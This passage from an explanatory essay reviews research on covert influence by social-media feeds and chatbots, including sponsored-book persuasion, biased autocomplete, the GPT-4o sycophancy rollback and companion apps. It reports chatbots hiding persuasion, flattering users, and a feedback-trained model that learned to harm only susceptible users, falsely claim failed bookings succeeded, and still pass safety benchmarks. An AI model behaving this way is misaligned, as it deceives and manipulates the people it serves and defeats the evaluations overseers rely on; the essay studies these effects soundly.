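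Piccardi and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in *Science* in November 2025, also asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X. About 74% had noticed no impact, though that figure includes the comparison groups, who had nothing to notice. The others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The study is still some of the most direct evidence of covert influence from a feed, because a week of different ranking changed how people felt about the other party, on average, and participants could not say what had been different.

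The experiment shows how hostile posts affect users, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of X's own ranking, because a chronological feed would have contained some of the same hostile posts from followed accounts. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* lists how long the effect lasts among the open questions.

### Six months on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. They held a competition for feed designs, picked three winners and added two designs of their own. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, through another presidential election.

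Two of the designs reordered the existing posts and comments. One moved up those that a Google classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the other also moved down insults and outrage. Two more replaced some political posts, one with posts that broke with party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

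The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers pooled the five designs, as they had planned, and found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between people's own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

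The two most effective designs, one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting outrage, each reduced polarization by a little over 0.04 SD. The estimates for the other three designs were also reductions, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The new rankings reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that a company can make its feed less polarizing without losing its audience. At least on X, the existing ranking was apparently not the best one even for holding attention.

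People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mostly from the designs that added news or challenged stereotypes. Upsetting news may have caused this, or the inserted posts may have displaced ones that people valued. The news design was among the best at reducing hostility, but it was also among the worst for users' experience and did not improve their knowledge of the news.

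The effect on polarization was barely statistically significant, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. Testing ten outcomes makes a false positive more likely, although three of the ten were significant, which is more than chance would normally produce. There was no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 people answered the last survey, but dropout rates were similar across groups.

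### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things and asked about different attitudes.

| Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Views on policy and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable polarization |
| Ranking off, X | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Ranking on, X | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
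| Hostile posts moved down or up, X | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | Not a main outcome |
| Five new rankings, Facebook, Reddit and X | 3 to 4 months by the last survey | Gap about 1.5 degrees smaller | Not a main outcome |

The most important difference among the first three rows is whether the study turned ranking on or off. The two studies that turned it off, on different platforms and in different years, found no effect, while the only study that turned it on found one. Guess and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a ranked feed having changed users' attitudes years earlier, though it doesn't show that this happened.

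Facebook and X also differ in how much political content their users see. Political posts made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, but nearly half of both feeds for Gauthier and colleagues' participants on X. A ranking system has less opportunity to change political opinions if few of the posts it ranks are political.

A study's findings also depend on which attitude it measures. Someone's warmth towards the two parties has usually built up over many years, while an opinion about a new criminal investigation may be a few weeks old. A study that measures only polarization, the distance between Democrats and Republicans, would miss a shift in which everyone's opinions moved equally far to the right.

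Switching to a chronological feed changes more than the amount of hostility users see, which may be why neither experiment with these feeds changed how users felt about political parties. On Facebook, the chronological feed had less incivility but more political content, and the two changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and removed almost all of them.

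The studies may disagree partly because some were too imprecise to detect small effects. The like-minded-sources experiment, from the same project as the one by Guess and colleagues, could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, so it would have missed an effect of 0.03 SD. Even in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the margin of error for party feelings works out to about 0.03 to 0.04 SD. "No detectable change" in the table therefore does not rule out effects as small as the one in the last row.

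Longer experiments did not produce larger effects, and the shortest changed feelings about political parties at least as much as the longest. But Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through the website, where the extension worked, and surveyed them the day after the experiment ended. Stray and colleagues' participants could still open the ordinary feed on their phones, where most people use social media, so they had less exposure to the changed feed. The effect may also fade as people get used to a new feed, but the experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle this.

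### Small averages and large numbers

Researchers often express these effects in years. Affective polarization in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the 1.5-degree effect found by Stray and colleagues equals about two and a half years of the increase. Piccardi and colleagues put theirs at about three years. Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-degree shift is meaningful for this reason. The comparison is useful for judging size, but it makes the effects sound more impressive than they are, because the yearly increase is small compared with the differences between people, and a week of gentler posts did not undo the causes of three years of rising polarization.

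A small shift in the average can still make a noticeable difference at the extremes. If hostility to the other party follows a bell curve in a population of a million people, about 22,750 of them are more than two standard deviations (SD) above the average. If everyone's hostility fell by 0.027 SD, about 21,330 people would still be above that level, or 6% fewer.

This calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. As with Facebook's experiment on emotions, the average could hide differences between people. A fall of 1.5 degrees could also mean that one person in twenty moved by 30 degrees and the others not at all. Most of the experiments are too small to tell these cases apart.

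X reaches about 21% of American adults, or some 54 to 55 million people, according to figures that Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, gave to Science Media Centre Spain. The effect of switching ranking on should not be applied to all of them, because it comes from active users who had previously avoided the ranked feed, and most of X's users have never avoided it. Applying it to everyone would mean that 5.5 in every hundred users, or about three million people, changed their minds about the investigations into Trump. Even then, these would not be three million changed votes, since party loyalty did not move.

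A platform-wide change could also have a larger effect than any of these experiments suggests. Each experiment changed the feeds of a tiny share of a platform's users, while everyone else went on posting for the old ranking. Changing the ranking for everybody would also alter what people post, the effect on supply that Clementson describes. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the benefits of their designs. But the benefits would shrink if people who post for attention learned to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, for example by presenting outrage as a compassionate personal story.

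## Can a chatbot steer choices and opinions without being noticed?

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and composes its replies piece by piece. It gives people a written answer, where a search engine gives them a list. A ranking system decides where each item appears without changing its wording, but a chatbot can choose which items to mention and write the descriptions itself.

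Suppose a man wants a thriller for a flight. A search page shows him ten titles with their publishers' blurbs, and he can skip the top two if he suspects that someone paid for them. If a publisher has paid for promotion in a chatbot, the chatbot might recommend that publisher's book warmly, compare it to a novel he mentioned earlier, and add that another book is slow. He can't scroll past the promotion, because it is part of the advice. He also can't see how the chatbot would have described the other book if its publisher had paid instead.

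A single biased answer can shift people's preferences. In one experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), a personal assistant gave people answers that favoured one candidate in an election. The number of people who preferred that candidate rose by 43.8% after one question and answer, and by about 59% after four. Preferences in the control groups moved by 7.1% at most. As in the experiments on search rankings, these figures are increases in the number of supporters, so the candidate's share of support rose by fewer percentage points.

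In principle, a chatbot's influence should be easier to notice than that of a ranked list, because a written recommendation contains claims that a reader can question.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can redirect shoppers and whether they notice. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books they saw as "sponsored" and did not tell most participants.

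One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. Everyone else talked to a chatbot, which looked up five books at a time, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. For one group of chatbot users, the sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described all the books neutrally. For another, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

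Two more groups, recruited about two weeks later, also used a chatbot that tried to persuade them. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled those books "Sponsored". For the other group, they told the model to hide that it was persuading.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk to one of five leading models. Three were American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers found no significant differences between the models.

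| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Same, told to hide its persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Because a random fifth of the books were sponsored, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book if promotion had no effect, however they chose. Placing the sponsored books first on the search page barely raised that rate. Salvi and colleagues accurately stress that persuasion nearly tripled the rate for search placement, but 20% is a more useful baseline because search placement had so little effect. Of every 80 people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book, the persuading chatbot persuaded about 41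 to choose a sponsored one.

Switching from search placement to chat placement added only 4.4 percentage points by itself, which could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. The experiment can't show how much of that increase came from conversation, because no group read equally persuasive descriptions in an ordinary list.

### What the shoppers noticed

After choosing, people reported whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and people who reported no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score was 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9%.

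Asking people who reported bias to name the books they suspected helps separate detection from general suspicion. On the search page, 11.7% of people reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. When the model had instructions to hide its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is not clearly more than on the search page. However, 68% of the books they named were sponsored, so some of these people had detected the persuasion.

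Persuasion was therefore easier to notice than placement, but most people still missed it. With the persuading chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if everyone who reported bias chose a sponsored book, about 39 in every 100 people chose one without reporting any. At most 20 of those would have done so anyway, so the chatbot steered at least 19, and probably more, without their noticing.

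### Labels and concealment

Salvi and colleagues predicted that the warning and labels would weaken the persuasion. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have helped moderately or not at all. Even a fall of 15.2 points would have left sponsored choices at 46%, more than twice the chance rate. The comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part at different times.

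Only 39.9% of people reported bias, even though the researchers had warned them about it and labelled the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's advice. Some people may also have thought that openly announced promotion didn't count as bias. If so, the low figure partly reflects how they understood the question and understates how much they knew about the promotion.

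Concealment made the chatbot harder to catch but also less persuasive. Salvi and colleagues consider a concealed persuader the most worrying case, because it still influences many people and hardly anyone detects it. But the openly enthusiastic chatbot probably steered more people who didn't notice. It steered about 41 people in every hundred, while the concealed one steered about 21. If the people they steered noticed as often as everyone else, about 32 of the 41 were unaware, compared with 18 of the 21. Concealment would therefore make more sense for a company worried about complaints, journalists or regulators than for one that wanted only to sell as many sponsored books as possible.

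### Faint praise for the other books

To see how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers listed eleven techniques and used three language models to check every description for them. They counted a technique only if all three models detected it, and the combined labels closely matched those of human annotators.

Chatbots that tried to persuade shoppers used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for other books, a gap of 96 percentage points. They also more often linked sponsored books to the shopper's tastes, a gap of 65 points. In rare cases, they made plainly false claims. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

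The chatbots also talked down the unsponsored books. They attached caveats or warnings to these books much more often than to sponsored ones (a gap of 55 points), and more often gave them flat descriptions with no reason to read them (a gap of 42 points). These two techniques were the most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book. Warm praise showed no such association, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it.

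These associations don't prove that caveats and flat descriptions caused the choices. The models adapted to each conversation, so a shopper who already liked a sponsored book may have prompted less enthusiastic descriptions of the others. If the caveats and flat descriptions did cause the choices, they would also help explain why so few people noticed. A remark that a book starts slowly sounds like honest advice. To recognise it as promotion for a different book, the shopper would need to know that the chatbot would not have made the remark if the slow book had been sponsored.

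When the researchers told the models to conceal their persuasion, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in length shrank from 67 words to 29. Differences in technique statistically account for a little over half of the drop in persuasion. The chatbots told to conceal their persuasion were subtler mainly because they treated the books more evenly, which also gave shoppers a fairer choice.

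### A dollar or the book

Next, the researchers offered everyone a choice between the book and a dollar. They then revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again.

Before the reveal, 37.6% of people who had used the persuading chatbot kept the book instead of taking the money, compared with 33.1% of people who had used the search page. The difference could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot had created real interest, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

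Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the promotion. Of the 404 people who had talked to the persuading chatbot (the persuasion group), about 152 had kept their book. After the disclosure, 26 of them switched to the dollar and the other 83% stayed with the book. Only 10 of about 133 switched in the search-page group, so the disclosure mattered more to the persuasion group.

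These figures include people whose book was not sponsored, who had little reason to reconsider. If people who kept their books chose sponsored ones as often as the rest of the group, about 93 of the 152 had a sponsored book. If all 26 who switched were among those 93, as many as 28% of people with sponsored books gave them up once they knew.

The evidence that people were really interested in the books is weaker than it looks. With or without a persuasive chatbot, most people preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Across all the groups, only 35.6% kept the book before the reveal and 31.6% after it. People who care so little about the books have little reason to resent being steered towards one. A sponsored book was also not a bad choice on average, since the researchers picked it at random from books that matched the same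 request.

(The researchers were unable to deliver the e-books and paid people their price instead. They found this out only after collecting the data, so participants had made their choices expecting a book.)

In a real shop, people spend their own money and may check a recommendation elsewhere, which the researchers had asked participants not to do. People may be harder to steer when buying a refrigerator or a pension, but they would lose more if a chatbot did steer them. Repeated use could make people more trusting or more suspicious, but each participant shopped only once.

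The experiment shows what current models can do when instructed to promote particular products. It does not show that any chatbot on the market has such instructions, although companies have begun to put advertising into chatbots. Without the instruction to persuade, the models in the neutral chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same style, which is some evidence against the stronger worry that models promote sponsored products without being told to.

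### Suggestions while writing

A language model can also influence opinions without addressing the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, while the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, like predictive text in an email program.

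When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the text to GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. It also sent a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. A suggestion then appeared letter by letter in grey, and the writer could accept it one word at a time. At first the suggestions tended to match the writer's opinion if the writer expressed it strongly, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

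People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Convenience explains some of this influence, since the people who wrote fastest were the most affected. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences were still clearly influenced. Overall, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions. About a quarter of the writers accepted no suggestions.

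The assistant also affected the opinions people reported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On the full scale of answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose own opinion probably matched the assistant's said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who probably disagreed with it, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. The people who probably disagreed were less likely to say that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. About a fifth of them said it had, compared with about a third of those who probably agreed with it.

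To work out who had agreed with the assistant, the researchers asked people afterward what they had believed before writing. These answers also differed by 0.14 SD depending on which assistant people had used. Like the essay writers in Bem and McConnell's experiment, some people may have misremembered their earlier opinion, which would have made them unlikely to notice that it had changed.

Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". They suspect it works partly through the act of writing, because people without firm opinions may infer what they think from what they have just written. New arguments alone don't seem to explain the result, since the assistant's influence already showed in people's first sentences and did not grow as they wrote.

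The researchers chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views, made the assistant strongly biased, and measured opinions within minutes. They were testing whether such an effect was possible, so its size is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary writing software. However, the assistant pushed opinions in both directions, so merely having an assistant can't explain the shift.

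*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the work with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of its bias. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that the team did the research partly because people already see such suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

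Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, which supports the idea that composing the text is part of the cause. It adds that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

### Open persuasion

Warnings can work when a chatbot argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject. They exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

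Before the conversation, a quarter of the people saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI companies try to correct for bias, with no mention of which way it leaned. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources from the opposing political side. Some of them also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from the party they opposed, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

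Warnings that led people to see ChatGPT as politically biased made them harder to persuade. ChatGPT's instructions were the same for everyone, so the warnings changed only what people believed about it. They also made people less open to a view that most economists hold. Such a warning can protect people from a biased chatbot, but it can also lead them to reject a sound argument.

The results may differ from those of the writing experiments because a chatbot's arguments are easier to resist than text people helped write. Someone who hears that ChatGPT favours the other party can discount its arguments as they read them. Someone who accepts half a sentence from a writing assistant and finishes it themselves would have to discount their own text. The difference may also come from the warnings, since a warning about the opposing party appeals to loyalties that a general warning about bias does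 not. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of warning on both kinds of software, so neither explanation is certain.

The economics conversations are examples of open persuasion. If a chatbot disputes someone's opinion for three rounds, that person will almost certainly notice that it disagrees. Many of the studies that find language models at least as persuasive as people also test written arguments or debates. These studies show how strong the influence can be, but they are not evidence that it goes unnoticed.

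The book experiment is harder to classify. With labels and a warning, people knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, and 55.5% still chose one, so most of the chatbot's influence didn't depend on hiding the sponsorship. But the labels disclosed only which books the chatbot favoured, not how it promoted them. People could know about the sponsorship and still not recognise that a caveat about one book was there to sell another.

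For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whether the labelled version is manipulation depends on how much of this remained hidden. The label makes no difference on Klenk's account. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random and told the model to push them, so it promoted them whether or not the shopper had any reason to want them, which is very close to Klenk's definition of carelessness about reasons.

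### Questions at the end of a reply

All these experiments used systems that researchers had deliberately biased. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) instead studies ordinary use, through the chat histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The participants used their right under European data law to obtain their records, then donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. Most took place before the study began recruiting, so the study can't have affected what people wrote in them.

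Karnam and colleagues found that "steering" by ChatGPT had become more common, but they use the word in an unusually mild sense. They count a reply as an attempt to steer if it ends with a follow-up question or a request for more information, and the attempt as successful if the user takes up the suggestion or provides the information. For example, steering succeeds when a user asks about headaches and then accepts ChatGPT's offer to list common triggers. The user can see the offer and may welcome it.

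Users followed ChatGPT's suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored it in 24.6%. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the remaining 57.1%. When it made one, users followed it about 43% of the time.

The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% later. This may exaggerate the change, because a conversation counts if the user accepts even one suggestion, so longer conversations are more likely to count even if the model behaves the same way throughout. It is also unclear whether suggestions make conversations longer, as the researchers propose, or longer conversations leave room for more suggestions.

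The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o classified the exchanges and agreed with human judges in 75% of a small sample. Everyone in the study had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations with it, so the results describe committed users.

People followed ChatGPT's suggestions most often when they treated it as a companion. They accepted at least one suggestion in 42.3% of these conversations, compared with 25.3% of those in which they used it as an adviser. Users also disclosed personal information in about 60% of the conversations in which they followed a suggestion, and in about 40% of those in which they only declined. Part of this difference comes from the definition, because a user who answers a request for more information about their situation counts as following a suggestion, and the answer may include something personal.

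The logs show a change that would have been hard for users to notice. Each question was in plain view at the end of a reply, but a user would have had to remember how often such questions appeared a year earlier to realise that they had become more common. These findings do not show that ChatGPT changed anyone's opinions or steered people against their wishes. A chatbot's question can be necessary for a useful reply, and the study did not assess whether the suggestions served the user.

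## Do chatbot makers face the same incentives as feed operators?

Chatbot makers face some of the same incentives as feed operators. Both record how people react, adjust their systems in response, and earn more if people come back. But a chatbot maker can also sell subscriptions, write rules for how its model should behave, and read the model's answers before releasing the model.

### Two loops compared

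OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules of behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so the total resembles a feed's ranking score.

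| | Ranked feed | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Clicks, replies, viewing time, mutes | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, usage patterns |
| What it optimises | A weighted sum of predicted reactions to each post | A weighted mix of reward signals, one of which is whether users like the answer |
| How often the system changes | New predictions each time the feed loads, and occasional changes to the weights | Five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year |
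| What the user sees | Posts in a certain order | One written answer |

A feed can respond to one person within minutes, but ChatGPT's training adapts much more slowly to any one person's weaknesses because it changes the model for everybody at once. The model can still adapt its answers to what a user says in a conversation, or to what its memory feature has stored about them.

OpenAI also tests each candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer and how they use the model. This adds a second feedback loop, with the same risk of selecting for unintended habits that Krueger and colleagues found in their simulations.

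### Where the comparison fails

The operator of an ad-funded feed earns more from each extra minute of use. A chatbot subscriber pays the same however many questions she asks, while the company pays for the computing power behind every answer. This gives the company a reason to answer quickly and keep conversations short. But it also needs her to renew, and she may be more likely to renew if the chatbot flatters her, so subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations more than the incentive to please.

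Written rules help because they give staff a standard other than popularity. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot maker can also put the same question to an old and a new model and compare the answers. Feed operators can test a new ranking too, but they can't read posts that haven't been written yet.

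OpenAI had subscriptions, written rules and tests in April 2025, when it released a model so sycophantic that it withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

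OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin", but he later welcomed the second, fuller one and compared it to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025).

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

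An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to leave his job to sell homemade candles. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Nobody has told the model to flatter, and the main signal still prefers candour. (OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

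OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease.

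That choice closely resembles a feed operator's mistake of treating engagement as proof of value. The model's fault was that it pleased people too much, so the trial users' approval couldn't reveal it.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so the company did not announce it in advance. Users who opened ChatGPT that weekend and read that their plans were brilliant had not been told that the model had changed. The flattery was so blatant that OpenAI caught it within days, but a milder shift might have pleased the same trial users and lasted much longer.

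OpenAI, the company at fault, wrote both accounts, and in the second it calls its explanation an early assessment. It has the data to retrain the model without the ratings signal and see how much of the flattery disappears, but it reports no such test in either account. It did promise to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

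It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, but the simulated recommenders showed that a system with a longer horizon can also gain by changing what satisfies people.

### Flattering only the people who reward it

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked with users played by other language models, the simulated users gave thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

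Researchers tested a chatbot in four situations, in which users confided a harmful urge, asked whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, leave out the dangers of risky choices, agree with extreme political opinions, and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Users could not see the booking tool, so they rewarded the false claims.

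In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore changed the conversations about harmful urges so that only some users rewarded it. Even when these susceptible users made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice. It gave everyone else good advice because they rated that more highly.

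This pattern is hard to see in an average. If a company reviewed 1,000 random conversations of this kind, about 20 would involve susceptible users. Even if the chatbot gave all 20 terrible advice, the share of bad answers would rise by only two percentage points. A standard benchmark may miss the behaviour entirely, since its questions don't contain the personal details that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues ran benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently from the original model.

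Two obvious remedies partly backfired. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, even up to 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a trick.

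The experiment's main weakness is that all the users were simulated, and the researchers chose how they would react. The researchers also admit that the setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in a family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one small model. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which seems plausible.

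Williams and colleagues also explain why ratings from users are riskier than ratings from paid reviewers. A model normally has no information about the reviewer judging its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on reviewers in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in the conversations they rate, so a model can learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

The GPT-4o update then showed in a real product that user ratings may push a model towards flattery. OpenAI describes a general change and doesn't report that the model targeted particular users. But its user trials relied on aggregate measures, which could easily miss such targeting. The company also says ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

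### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy continued after the update was withdrawn. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

The figure is easy to misread because it appears to average three gaps in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. When other Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts.

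The Reddit result is the weakest of the three. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models could give only one of two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared half of the posters. The other two rates leave out replies that took no explicit position, and a typical model took a position on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The models were therefore much more likely than people to endorse users when they passed judgement, but they often didn't pass judgement.

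The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test the effects of such endorsement. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as justified, and the other as unjustified. In the other two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a single reply.

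| Flattering compared with critical chatbot | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the adviser again | 13% higher in the experiment that reports a percentage | 13% higher |

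People who imagined being in a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Three-quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a flattering one.

People trusted the flattering chatbot more, but they didn't seem to recognise it as flattering. Some called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the earlier version of the paper, users of the flattering and critical chatbots mentioned objectivity about equally often. So the influence was covert in an important sense, because people could see that the chatbot agreed with them and still think it was impartial. In one experiment, people who thought the adviser was more objective were also more strongly affected.

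Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not protect them. In another comparison, everyone read replies written by a model, but the researchers told half of the readers that a person had written them. Those readers trusted the writer more, but the flattery changed views by about as much in both groups.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took neutral replies as support. The critical chatbot was also instructed to find fault whatever the person had done. Some people may have disliked it because it was unfair, in which case the results overstate how much they would prefer flattery to good advice. The study measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether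 they apologised or came back to the chatbot.

A company that judged these two chatbots by ratings and return visits would still choose the flattering one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

The resemblance to social media is strongest in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

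Researchers had GPT-4o play a user in six popular companion apps. In each app, it held 200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional tactics to keep the user there, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or describing the companion physically holding the user back.

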